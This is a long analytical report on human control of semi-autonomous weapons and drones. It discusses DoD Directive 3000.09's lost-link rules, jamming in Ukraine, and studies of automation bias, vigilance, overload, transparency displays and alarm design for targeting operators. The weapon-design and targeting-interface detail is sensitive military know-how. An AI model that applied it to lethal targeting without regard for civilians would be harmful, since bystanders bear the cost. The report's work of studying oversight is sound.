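| Weapon can't complete an engagement as intended | It must stop or "seek" operator input if it can't meet the intended time | It must stop or "obtain" operator input, and the limits also cover area and other constraints |
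| Unauthorized parties | Programs must minimize failures that could give them control | Design must reflect the consequences of their "interfering" |
| Operator-supervised defenses exempt from senior review | Defense of crewed bases, and onboard defense of crewed platforms | Also networked defense from another location, and defense of uncrewed vehicles |

Much of the 2012 rule survives indirectly. If a drone switches to choosing its own targets when it loses contact, and its users intend this, it has an autonomous mode and needs senior review unless an exemption applies. The 2012 rule was only one of the conditions for avoiding senior review, so a weapon that did not meet it could still be submitted for approval.

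The 2023 text is also stricter about a weapon that can't complete an engagement as intended. The weapon has to "obtain" input before continuing, so if the link is dead, it has to stop. But the rule does not apply if the weapon can still hit the approved target within the intended time and area.

The deletion still matters because engineers could test compliance with the old rule by cutting the link in a trial and seeing whether the weapon attacked anything new. The 2023 classification depends on how the weapon's users intend it to function, which is harder to check. The Precepts Guide still recommends a safe state but does not require one.

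The wider exemptions add to the problem. An operator-supervised weapon is supposed to let its operator intervene even after a failure, including one caused by a lost link. If the weapon is far from the base it defends and has only one link, it is hard to see how the operator could intervene after losing it.

Public criticism has focused on related changes. When the 2023 edition came out, Human Rights Watch objected to the removal of several references to "control", including the 2012 phrase about losing control of a system to unauthorized parties. Its review, which did not discuss the lost-link rule, argued that "control" covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. An unnamed Pentagon official defended the deletion as a matter of "technical accuracy", saying that people had asked how control differed from judgment and that it was cleaner to focus on judgment.

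The official's defense is reasonable on unauthorized parties, because the 2023 text still covers them. "Interfering" may be broader than taking control, since a jammer can block an abort without commanding the weapon. But Human Rights Watch's distinction applies to a lost link, because an operator whose link is jammed can still judge that the attack should stop but can't act on that judgment.

Without the lost-link rule, more depends on the senior review, which the public can hardly assess. Human Rights Watch cites a department spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through that review. When the group's researchers and others asked in January 2023, the official they asked would not comment on individual weapons. The department could restore the lost-link rule in its current revision of the directive.

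### Jamming and onboard guidance in Ukraine

Jamming in Ukraine has given both sides a reason to let drones finish an attack without a command link. The drones in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb could do this with targets their operators had chosen. According to Just Security, Russia went further with the V2U, a loitering munition it deployed in February 2025. Its sensors and software let it operate where radio control is impossible, and it can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. Ukrainian intelligence, which is not a neutral source, called it autonomous.

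The American Switchblade 600 uses the same idea in a more limited way. Just Security reports that earlier versions could pursue a selected target after losing the link, but that operators did most of the flying and gave up control only in the final dive.

This onboard terminal guidance suits a low-flying drone, which often loses its link near the target, where hills and buildings block the radio signal and jammers may be close. At 60 meters per second, a drone that loses its link 300 meters from the target flies for 5 seconds without contact with the operator. If it loses the link 6 kilometers away, it flies for 100 seconds, long enough for a launcher moving at 10 meters per second to travel a kilometer and for civilians to enter the area. The operator chose the target in both cases, but in the second her information is much older when the drone strikes.

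A drone with terminal guidance remains semi-autonomous as long as it follows only the target the operator selected. If it loses that target, the same camera and processor may also be able to search for another. The two functions may differ by a few lines of software, so a weapons program that adds terminal guidance to counter jamming should test what the drone does when it loses both the command link and the target.

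Designers can sometimes avoid the choice by connecting the drone to its operator with a fiber-optic cable. Radio jamming doesn't affect the cable, so the operator can watch and steer until impact. However, the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

International rules could also limit what a drone does without a link. A United Nations expert group in Geneva was considering a draft that required a human to check targets chosen by AI before a strike. A weapon that chose its target while out of contact could not have met that requirement. According to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language account of a Washington Post report, American and Russian diplomats had the provision removed on the last day of the session, which ended on September 4, 2026. The draft is advisory but could lead to a binding treaty.

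## How automation weakens the operator's situational awareness

An operator can approve an attack without understanding the scene, even with a working link and authentic video. Automation can be part of the cause, because software that finds and follows targets takes over work that used to keep the operator informed. It also changes what she looks at and chooses to check.

Suppose the drone's operator approves the shot at the rocket launcher while a bus is catching up with it. Perhaps the software had followed the launcher for twenty minutes, so she never built up her own picture of the traffic. Perhaps the display marked the road as clear, and she accepted that without looking. After six hours of watching empty roads, she may have stopped noticing small changes, or she may have been dealing with three other alerts. In each case, the log would show the same valid approval.

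| Problem | Cause | Sign in the operator's behavior | What makes it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-the-loop problem | She watches software do a task instead of doing it herself | She is slow to understand the scene and take over when the software fails | Software that makes choices as well as gathering information; little practice by hand |
| Automation bias | She uses the machine's output in place of other evidence | She follows wrong advice, or misses something the machine did not flag | A long record of good advice; unclear evidence; little time |
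| Decline of vigilance | Her attention fades during a long watch | She notices less, or reacts later, as the watch goes on | Rare or faint signals; fatigue |
| Overload | Events arrive faster than she can judge them | Decisions pile up, checks get shorter, and she confuses one object with another | Events that bunch together; short deadlines |

These problems can occur together, and fixing one can worsen another. For example, giving more of the work to software relieves overload but also takes the operator further out of the loop.

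### The out-of-the-loop problem

People generally understand a situation better when they have to act in it. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris tested this with a navigation task in which an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human experts) made some or all of the decisions. When the system failed, participants with low situational awareness took longer to make decisions. Participants stayed more aware when they kept more control, and intermediate levels of automation worked best. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Participants who only watched the system's choices had less reason to work out why they were right.

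*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) tested a division of work closer to that in a semi-autonomous weapon. Twelve pilots flew a simulator while watching lights and gauges for faults and attacking ground targets that appeared about once a minute. With partial automation, the computer found and identified each target, and the pilot released the weapon. With full automation, the computer also released the weapon. The pilots responded to faults in 3.28 seconds on average under partial automation and 3.81 seconds under full automation. Hancock took this as support for leaving weapon release to the pilot.

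The result is encouraging for semi-autonomous weapons but indirect. The half-second gap concerns lights and gauges, not the target, and neither time differed significantly from the pilots' time when they did everything by hand. In the fully automated trial, the computer also chose the wrong weapon for the last target. The pilots knew they would have to report how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly, and only one missed the error. With only 12 chances, the true miss rate could still be as high as about one in three.

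The out-of-the-loop problem also has a slower form, in which people lose skills they no longer practice. After a year in which software did all the tracking, even an alert crew may do badly when a fault forces them to follow a vehicle by hand. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, erodes the abilities people need to supervise them. This is a position paper, and much of the research it cites concerns work such as programming and essay writing, so it gives a reason to test weapon crews for skill loss but doesn't show how fast they would lose their skills.

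### Automation bias

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice, for example by approving an attack on a fuel truck because the software labeled it a rocket launcher. In an error of omission, she fails to act because the software gave no warning, for example by overlooking a bus that it did not mark.

Automation can weaken the situational awareness of a semi-autonomous weapon's operator because she often enters the process late. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain use a ten-level scale of automation. Level 5 requires a person's consent, while level 6 allows only a veto. They warn of automation bias at both levels because the person confirms a final answer without working through the steps that led to it.

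Researchers tested computer recommendations for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that commanders would be able to redirect in flight. The US Navy expected to have as many as 128 missiles in one strike, so a controller would need help to find the best one for a target that had just appeared. Sixty-four engineering students, who had trained for about an hour and a half, chose missiles from a printed grid. Each student did one trial with the grid alone and another in which the computer ranked three possible missiles, using small circles. Half the students received intelligence in their briefing that the computer had not taken into account, which made its recommendation wrong.

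The students decided significantly faster with the recommendations but were no more accurate overall. Those who received a wrong recommendation made significantly more errors than those who received a correct one. The designers then left recommendations out of the next prototype, which would only list the missiles that could reach the target.

This is reasonable evidence that a recommendation can mislead, although Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that their test does not establish cause and effect. The students given the wrong recommendation also had an extra piece of intelligence to weigh, so some of their errors may have come from having a harder problem. None of the students had worked as missile controllers, because nobody had yet done the job.

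Pilots have shown a similar pattern. Cummings and Guerlain describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots had to deal with ice forming on their aircraft. Those with a computer aid did better than those without one when its advice was right, and worse when its advice was wrong. Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how often it is right and how much each kind of outcome matters. If a correct recommendation brings a benefit *g*, a wrong one does harm *h*, and *p* is the proportion of correct recommendations, the aid helps on balance when

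*p* > *h* / (*g* + *h*)

If a wrong recommendation does 50 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the aid has to be right more than 98% of the time to do more good than harm. It has to be right far more often than that if a correct recommendation saves a few seconds and a wrong one kills a bus full of passengers.

A very reliable aid creates a problem because the operator rarely sees it fail. Suppose the software mislabels one target in 200, and an operator has reviewed 300 of its recommendations. There is about a 22% chance that all 300 were correct (0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22). If they were, her experience with the software gives her no reason to look closely at the next one. She may correctly believe that the software is usually reliable and still approve an attack she should have refused.

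Frequent requests for approval further weaken the operator's situational awareness. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people supervising AI agents must approve so many steps that they stop paying close attention. They also point out that people agree with a machine more readily if they see its answer before forming their own. Operators see the machine's answer first when a targeting aid gives them a ready-made list of vehicles, as the Army's ATLAS prototype does.

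### Simulated decisions to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how far people would follow a machine when a mistake would mean killing civilians. In their first experiment, 135 participants each played the operator of an armed drone. According to UC Merced's news article *Study*, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike.

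Each participant went through 12 trials:

1. Eight aerial images flashed by, each for 0.65 seconds and each marked with a symbol for an enemy or an ally.
2. One of the images came back without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had shown an enemy or an ally.
3. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with the answer. It did so at random, which the participants did not know.
4. The participant answered again, then decided whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

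When the robot agreed, participants kept their answer 98.8% of the time. When it disagreed, they changed their answer in 58.3% of cases and reversed the decision about killing in 61.9%. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8% in the trials where the robot disagreed. UC Merced reports this final accuracy more loosely, as about 50%. The loss was smaller across all trials because the robot agreed in half of them, and participants then nearly always kept their first answers. Overall accuracy must have been about 63%.

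The participants did not follow the robot blindly. If they had changed 58.3% of their answers regardless of whether those answers were right, their accuracy after a disagreement would have been

(0.721 × 0.417) + (0.279 × 0.583) ≈ 0.46

They did somewhat better than that because they were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. They were also less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "ally". Those who kept their answers had initially been more confident (66 out of 100) than those who changed them (49). Participants who thought the robot was intelligent deferred to it more often.

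"Overtrust" fairly describes the outcome, but it may not describe the participants' reasoning. Nobody told them whether their answers were right, so they could not discover that the advice was worthless. The robot had warned them that it could make mistakes, but someone who is only half sure of an answer still has good reason to listen to a partner that might know better. A weapon crew is in a similar position when it uses software that it cannot check at the time.

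The task differed from a crew's work in other respects, and Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend it to model real target identification. Participants had to remember an image that had flashed past, whereas a drone's operator can often look again, zoom in or wait, so they probably depended on the robot more than a crew with a live picture would. But they had committed to an answer before they heard the robot's, which should have made them harder to sway than an operator who sees the machine's label first.

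In the first experiment, a life-sized robot in the room and its image on a screen had the same influence on decisions. The second experiment used only virtual robots, and participants trusted the most humanlike version slightly more than the least humanlike one. Whichever version disagreed with them, they reversed most of their decisions. A targeting display therefore can't be assumed safe just because it has no face or body, although neither experiment tested a plain label on a map.

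### Long watches

Hancock explains that automating a task leaves the operator with the job of monitoring the automation, and people are poor at monitoring for long periods. Their vigilance can decline even if the machine gives no advice, and a guard who watches a fence with her own eyes for eight hours has the same problem. This decline therefore differs from automation bias, in which a fully alert operator relies on the machine too much.

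Suppose an operator notices 95% of the vehicles entering a restricted area in the first hour of her watch and 80% in the fourth. Her detection rate has dropped by only about a sixth, but the share of vehicles she misses has quadrupled. She may do much better after a rest, but a rest would help less if she had missed the vehicles because the software did not flag them.

Simulator studies can easily understate this decline. Hancock's longest trials lasted six minutes, and a target appeared about once a minute. He notes that real targets are much rarer and that the short trials may have concealed the effects of a long watch. An air-defense crew may wait weeks for a single hostile aircraft while hundreds of harmless ones pass. Hancock's pilots also did nearly everything right, which led him to suggest that designers can make a task so easy that the operator gets bored.

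A lapse of attention can be fatal at any time with an operator-supervised weapon. It becomes just as dangerous with a semi-autonomous weapon once the operator has approved a target and the weapon is waiting for the right moment to fire, because she has to notice a bus approaching the target herself.

### Too many events at once

Overload can cause the same mistakes as a long watch with too little to do. It can happen without a massed attack, because objects that appear at random will sometimes bunch together and form a queue, even if the operator has enough time on average.

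Suppose that each object takes her *s* seconds to judge and that a new one appears every *a* seconds on average, at random. The share of her time that she is busy is *u* = *s*/*a*, and standard queueing theory gives the average wait before she can start on an object:

wait = *u* × *s* / [2(1 − *u*)]

With 15 seconds for each decision, the results are as follows.

| A new object every | Share of time busy | Average wait |
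|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 50% | 7.5 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 75% | 22.5 seconds |
| 16 seconds | 94% | 112.5 seconds |

Between the last two rows, the interval between objects changes by only four seconds, but the wait becomes five times as long. A crew that copes well in one exercise may therefore fail in another that is only slightly busier. The formula also assumes that the operator spends the full 15 seconds on every object. A real operator will probably hurry as the queue grows, which shortens the queue but makes the checks less thorough.

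In tests of decision-making in demanding missions, even experienced teams periodically lost awareness of the situation, often because of the limits of memory and shared attention. One typical error was mixing up track numbers, the labels that identify objects on a display, such as recalling track 7003 as 7033. In a weapon system, this mistake could lead an operator to apply a correct judgment to the wrong aircraft.

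Overload also increases automation bias. In an experiment on planning Tomahawk strikes, people used the computer's help significantly more often under time pressure. This is sensible if the help is good, but they are then relying on the computer more when they have less time to check its output.

### Whether more automation makes failures worse

The best-known account of how the amount of automation affects safety is the "lumberjack effect", named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. According to this model, more automation helps people and machines perform better together while it works, but makes their performance drop further when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues tested the model in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies and later defended it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

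The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each study from least to most automated and correlated this ranking with the participants' scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that scores rose with every increase in automation, and −1 that they fell with every increase.

| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
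| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |

The first result is strong, but the result for awareness was barely statistically significant, and the studies disagreed. Awareness fell with more automation in five, did not change in four and rose in two. Because the method used ranks, the figures give the direction of an effect but not its size, so a designer can't tell from them whether an operator will take two seconds or two minutes longer to respond.

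The trade-off looked much sharper when automation went beyond gathering and analyzing information and began to choose the action. In the six studies of such automation, the correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. This would be important for semi-autonomous weapons, because software that recommends which vehicle to attack begins to choose for the operator, while software that marks every vehicle on the road only informs her. But the −0.90 seems to come from only two of the six studies, since the others did not measure performance after a breakdown. It is a good reason for caution about recommendations, but it is not yet reliable enough to base a design on.

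Fourteen of the 18 studies used students, one used Air Force personnel who were new to the task, and three used experts. Relying on students is a serious weakness, because an expert might keep a mental picture of the situation that a student never had.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack model on expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The study compared running test procedures manually with running them at three degrees of computer automation. According to Wickens and colleagues, fault handling did not get worse with more automation, and awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model has little to offer the designers of complex systems.

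Wickens and colleagues object that the experiment tested the failure of a valve in the plant while the computer aid kept working. The drone equivalent would be testing whether a good targeting aid helps the crew when a missile jams on its rack, when the more worrying case is an aid that mislabels a bus. They also argue that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important rather than whether they knew the current readings. The experiment did not measure routine performance, they add, and may have had too few crews to reveal a difference. The operators' own ratings suggested they did feel further out of the loop with more automation.

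Wickens and colleagues have a stake in the model, but the objection about the valve is convincing, so the nuclear study neither confirms nor refutes the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning also make a broader argument that the objection does not affect. In an exchange with another researcher, they maintain that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple laboratory tasks may not predict what happens in a control room. Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect's relevance to complex work is an open question.

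The same uncertainty applies to weapon crews. None of the experiments described here tested a trained crew on a familiar weapon system with a targeting aid that failed without warning. Real stakes might make such a crew more careful than a student with a printed grid, but fear, fatigue and months of good results from the software could make it less careful. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

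### When automation raises awareness

Supporters of automation reply that an operator who no longer has to keep a camera pointed at a moving vehicle can watch the rest of the road. This is plausible, and some evidence supports it. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) is one of the two studies in the 2014 meta-analysis in which awareness rose with more automation. In this experiment, 30 participants worked on a changing control task with various divisions of labor between person and computer. Their reported workload also rose, so the gain in awareness did not come simply from having less to do.

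Hancock's experiment might have been a good test, because an automated targeting system gave pilots more time to fly accurately. He reports that they flew more accurately with automation, and most accurately when it was full. But the average errors printed in the article are larger for automated trials than for manual ones, so the result is weak evidence.

Studies of cars show that drivers who turn their freed attention to other tasks while the car helps with the driving are less aware of the road than drivers who do everything themselves. Other findings on partly automated cars are mixed, as Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in the introduction to their meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. In some studies, drivers looked away from the road much more with the automation on. Some studies found a poorly balanced workload, while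 others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

For a weapon crew, as with ATLAS, the gain depends on how commanders use the time saved. An operator who spends it studying the traffic around one launcher should be better able to notice the bus, but one who is given more targets may have no attention to spare.

Adding a person to a good machine does not guarantee a better decision. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred in decision-making tasks. When the AI was better than the people, the combination did worse than the AI alone; when it was not, the combination did better than either alone. Wilson and colleagues infer that better models may lead to worse outcomes.

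That inference goes too far because the comparison is with the better of the two partners, not with the person alone. If a crew identifies 80% of vehicles correctly, the software 90% and the two together 86%, the combination is less accurate than the software alone but more accurate than the crew alone. Labeling vehicles is also only part of the operator's task. Software that identifies the rocket launcher correctly every time may have no information about whether the vehicle behind it is carrying passengers, and the decision to hold fire then depends on what the operator has noticed herself.

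## How displays and tasks can keep the operator informed

Designers try to keep the operator aware of the scene through the display and the tasks they leave to her. Her commanders also affect her awareness, because they decide how many weapons she supervises, how she trains and how long her watches last.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets the basic requirements for the display. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, and the directive also has rules on status, the division of work, and switching functions on and off.

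### From the directive's wording to a test

The directive gives no figures for these duties, so each program has to decide what counts as clear. The drone's requirements might look like this, with example numbers.

| Duty in the directive | Possible requirement | How a tester checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable to trained operators | After a five-second look, at least 95% of trained operators can point to the selected vehicle and state the missile's next action | Show operators new scenes, then cover the screen and ask |
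| Clear about who does what | The display marks every step, from tracking to timing the shot, as the operator's or the machine's | Pause at each step, ask who acts next, and count wrong answers |
| Transparent about status | The display shows each barrier's measured state within one second, and "unknown" if the measurement stops | Move a barrier on an inert missile, then unplug its sensor |
| Clear procedures for switching on and off | An operator can switch off automatic tracking within three seconds from any screen | Time operators wearing gloves, in every mode |

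By the 3/*n* rule, about 60 operators would have to pass the first test without a single error to demonstrate the 95% figure.

The word "trained" leaves a loophole, because a program can respond to a confusing display by lengthening the training course instead of fixing the display. The directive partly closes this loophole by including "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes in its definition of a failure. If trained crews keep selecting the wrong vehicle, the weapon has therefore failed, even though every component works.

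Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior review can be fielded, three officials must verify that its interface and training have proved adequate to support human judgment. The same interface rules apply to a purely semi-autonomous weapon, but no senior official has to confirm that it meets them, so much depends on the program's own requirements and testers.

A survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, suggests that such requirements can be weak. The GAO questioned ten officials from ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, which include oversight, verification and real-time monitoring.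 Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But the office that teaches programs about the tenets had filled only three of its ten positions by February, so teams may struggle to get help.

### What the machine is doing, why, and what it expects

Researchers use the term "agent transparency" for how well an interface helps an operator understand an automated system's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. The definition, which appears in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022), comes from Chen and colleagues (2014). Their model, called SAT for "situation awareness-based agent transparency", draws on Endsley's three levels of awareness and has three levels of its own:

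1. **What the machine is doing.** The drone's display might show that the software is following vehicle 3 and proposes to attack it with the left missile.
2. **Why.** The display might outline the shape that the software matched to a launch tube, and show that dust hides the rear of the vehicle.
3. **What it expects next.** The display might mark the point on the road where the missile should hit in eight seconds, with a circle for the likely error.

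All three levels describe the machine, but the operator also has to understand the road. If the software doesn't look for civilian vehicles, even a complete account of its reasoning will leave out the bus. Herrmann similarly argues that when a self-parking car is about to roll onto the soil around a tree, the driver should be able to tell whether the sensors cannot detect this kind of hazard or the software has misread their data. The drone's display should therefore distinguish "no bus detected" from "not searching for buses", because a plain green road could mean either.

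### What experiments on explanations have found

The evidence on transparency is mostly encouraging. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, about half of them on military tasks. It found a trend toward better awareness and performance with more transparency, without extra workload, when people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it. The results varied with the task and with how far designers had built the machine's explanations into the main display. Two earlier reviews, each covering five experiments, had found no consistent gain in performance from more transparency.

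A later experiment tested the effect of a fuller explanation. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, weighing travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could discover the vehicle. A software adviser recommended one of the two and was right 75% of the time. The display always showed how the adviser weighted the three factors. For half the missions, it also showed how the adviser had made its calculations and the predicted effect of the surroundings.

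With the fuller display, the students judged more accurately when to accept the advice. They also decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the adviser more. The task was close to a military one, but the students chose which vehicles to send rather than which targets to attack. A quarter of the advice was wrong, so they had far more reason to check it than a crew whose software errs once in 200 cases.

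Overall accuracy can also improve without the operator catching any more of the machine's errors. Suppose an operator with the same 75%-reliable adviser accepts 80% of its correct recommendations and rejects 60% of its wrong ones. Her overall accuracy is

(0.75 × 0.80) + (0.25 × 0.60) = 0.75

If an explanation leads the operator to accept 90% of the correct recommendations and changes nothing else, her accuracy rises to 82.5%. But she still approves 40% of the wrong recommendations, which are the dangerous errors when the system is a weapon.

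Similarly, in two earlier experiments by members of the same group, fuller explanations did more to help people accept good advice than reject bad advice, and they made people more inclined to agree with the advice. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which fuller explanations made people worse at telling right advice from wrong.

Explanations can raise trust without making decisions more accurate. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues independently varied how much information participants received about a decision and whether the software recommended an answer. Participants reported higher trust with the most information than with a medium amount, but additional information improved decisions only when the software also made a recommendation. In *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021),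 people's trust in the interface differed significantly between four versions of a display (*p* = 0.005), but their ratings of their familiarity with the situation did not (*p* = 0.591).

On a targeting display, a clear image of the target is more useful to the operator than an argument for the software's label. If the software mistakes a pipe on a fuel truck for a launch tube, a box around the pipe labeled "launch tube" may make the error more convincing. A sharp close-up gives the operator a chance to see that it is a pipe. The display could also show the software's second most likely label, which would prompt her to look for what distinguishes a launcher from a fuel truck.

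Reading this information takes time and attention. *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* explains that information can spare people needless guessing, but long descriptions and complicated animations add to their workload. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that most studies have found that transparency leaves decision time unchanged or shortens it. But a crew with ten seconds for each incoming object has less slack than most participants in those studies, and an explanation that takes three seconds to read would use almost a third of that time.

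### Showing uncertainty and the age of data

If the software attaches a confidence level to each label, the operator can concentrate on the doubtful ones. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this by telling about half of their students whether the adviser was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. The information had no overall effect on accuracy, decision time, workload or trust. The students did use it. When confidence was lower, they rejected more of the wrong advice, but they also rejected more of the right advice and took longer to decide.

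Other results are mixed. McGuirl and Sarter studied pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Those who saw the aid's current confidence were less prone to automation bias, but many rejected any advice with low confidence. Bartlett and McCarley found no benefit from several numerical formats. But *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of research on trust in automation, describes an experiment in which a robot's confidence indicator reduced both excessive and insufficient reliance.

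A confidence level helps only if it is accurate. Testers can collect 500 labels that the software marked as 90% certain and check that about 450 are correct, but the result may not hold for places and vehicles outside the test. The 2017 survey raises the possibility that there is no way to quantify a model's future performance in an environment where it has never been used. Software that has never seen a particular type of fuel truck may label it a launcher with high confidence, so low-confidence warnings can't be the only thing that prompts the operator to look carefully.

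Age is easier to display than confidence. If a hill hides the bus, the software can draw a circle around its last known position and let the circle grow:

radius = top speed × time since the last observation

If a bus can travel at 15 meters per second, the circle around its last known position has a radius of 150 meters after ten seconds. If the circle reaches the launcher, the operator should assume the bus may be there. A bare symbol at the last known position would make the bus appear to have stopped. On a busy road, however, the circles soon overlap and make the display hard to read. A program could draw circles only for vehicles that might reach the target before the missile does.

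### Modes, barriers and controls

The drone's software might track the launcher by camera and switch to estimating its position when the launcher passes under trees. The symbol on the screen keeps moving smoothly, even though the launcher is no longer visible to the camera. If the display doesn't alert the operator to the change, she may approve an attack without realizing that the position is an estimate. The alert should show what has changed and what she must now do, and it should stay visible until she acknowledges it.

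Directive 3000.09 defines a "state transition matrix", which describes how a system can move from one operating state to another. A system with six states has up to 30 possible transitions, and testers can trigger each one to see whether operators notice. They should include the return to automatic operation after an intervention. When a program adds or revises a state after initial operational testing, the directive calls for further tests of it, and a change to the matrix may mean testing the whole system again.

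Showing each barrier's measured state takes extra sensors, which can fail too. A faulty sensor may keep a mechanic away from a safe missile, which wastes time but is much better than letting the mechanic approach an unsafe one.

Controls should also work the same way across systems, because people under pressure fall back on habit. If the button that aborts an attack on one drone approves it on another, an operator who changes drones may launch a missile while trying to abort the attack. Testers can measure this risk by training operators on one system, moving them to the other and counting wrong actions during sudden emergencies. Standard controls also make a poor layout harder to improve, since any change means modifying every system and retraining every crew.

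### Limiting alarms

An alarm can direct the operator's attention to the bus, but she learns to ignore it if too many of its warnings are false. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass near possible targets and ten of them are in danger. An alarm that detects 95% of the endangered vehicles and wrongly sounds for 5% of the others will sound about 59 times. Only 9 or 10 of those alarms, about 16%, will be genuine.

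The designers could make the alarm less sensitive, so that it detects 80% of the endangered vehicles and wrongly sounds for 1% of the others. It then sounds about 18 times, and 8 of those alarms are genuine. The operator has much more reason to respond to each alarm, but the system misses two endangered vehicles instead of at most one. Which setting protects more people depends on how often she responds under each, and the designers can learn that only by testing both with operators.

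Graded alarms can keep more of the sensitivity. Besides "ok" and "too high", they can show "potentially too high". Tatasciore and colleagues cite studies in which people used graded alarms better than two-level ones, presumably because they could estimate how likely a real problem was. On the drone, a possible conflict might change the color of a vehicle's symbol, while a probable one would sound a tone and suspend the approval.

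### Keeping the operator at work

Hancock's results on weapon release suggest that designers can counter the out-of-the-loop problem by leaving the operator some work that software could do.

*Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020) compared ways of supervising groups of robots. In one version, operators had to direct the robots' behavior to complete the task. In another, the robots could reach decisions without them. Having to direct the robots may have improved the operators' perception of what the robots were doing. It also came with less mental demand, but physical demand and effort were lower when the robots could decide without the operators. The results on awareness also depended on which level of awareness the researchers measured, so the experiment does not identify a best division of work.

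The operator's remaining tasks should make her look at what matters for the decision. Keeping a camera on a moving launcher keeps her busy but may narrow her view to the launcher. Marking the other vehicles on the road takes a few seconds and makes her search for the bus.

In adaptive task sharing, the division of work changes with the operator's workload. Software might take over camera control when several alerts arrive together and return it when the road is quiet. This could relieve overload without leaving her idle for hours, but each handover is a mode change that she can miss. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* describes a framework by Lyons in which the machine would display its estimate of the operator's state and the current allocation of tasks.

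Adaptive sharing needs a firm limit in a semi-autonomous weapon. If software takes over target selection whenever the operator is too busy, the weapon becomes autonomous just when she is least able to supervise it. The software can safely take over work such as camera control, but if that doesn't reduce her load enough, the weapon should hold fire.

### Asking for the operator's judgment first

The operator can also label a vehicle before the software reveals its own label. If she identifies 80% of vehicles correctly and the software 90%, and their errors are independent, both are wrong only 2% of the time:

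0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02

With only two possible labels, they disagree on 26% of vehicles, and the method's protection comes from looking at those vehicles again. Dust or darkness makes the same vehicle hard for both to identify, so their errors will not be fully independent, and both will be wrong in more than 2% of cases.

The robot experiment by Holbrook and colleagues showed that people also abandon sound first judgments. When the operator and the machine disagree on a label, the system should therefore block approval until the operator has new evidence, such as a view from another angle or a colleague's independent label. If the display only has her choose between the two labels, she may switch to the machine's.

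Withholding the machine's advice completely seems to go too far. Gegoff and colleagues found that people decided faster and more accurately when they got a recommendation, although they also found signs that people examined the information more closely without one. The experiment did not test a recommendation that appears only after the person has answered. Asking for the operator's answer first adds little delay to an attack that allows several minutes, but it may be impractical when four objects are incoming and the operator has ten seconds for each.

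### How many weapons one person can supervise

Robotics researchers estimate the number of machines that one person can handle by comparing how long a machine can run alone with how long it then needs attention:

number of machines = 1 + (time alone ÷ time needing attention)

If each drone can fly by itself for 180 seconds and then needs the operator for 45, the formula gives five drones. But that number leaves her no spare time and assumes the drones never need her at the same time.

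| Drones | Share of her time they need | Chance that another drone needs her when one does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | 60% | 36% |
| 4 | 80% | 49% |
| 5 | 100% | 59% |

The figures in the last column hold only if the drones need attention independently and at random. Events in combat tend to cluster, so the real figures are probably worse. A 45-second wait is harmless if a drone needs a new route, but not if it has an approved target and a bus is 12 seconds from that target.

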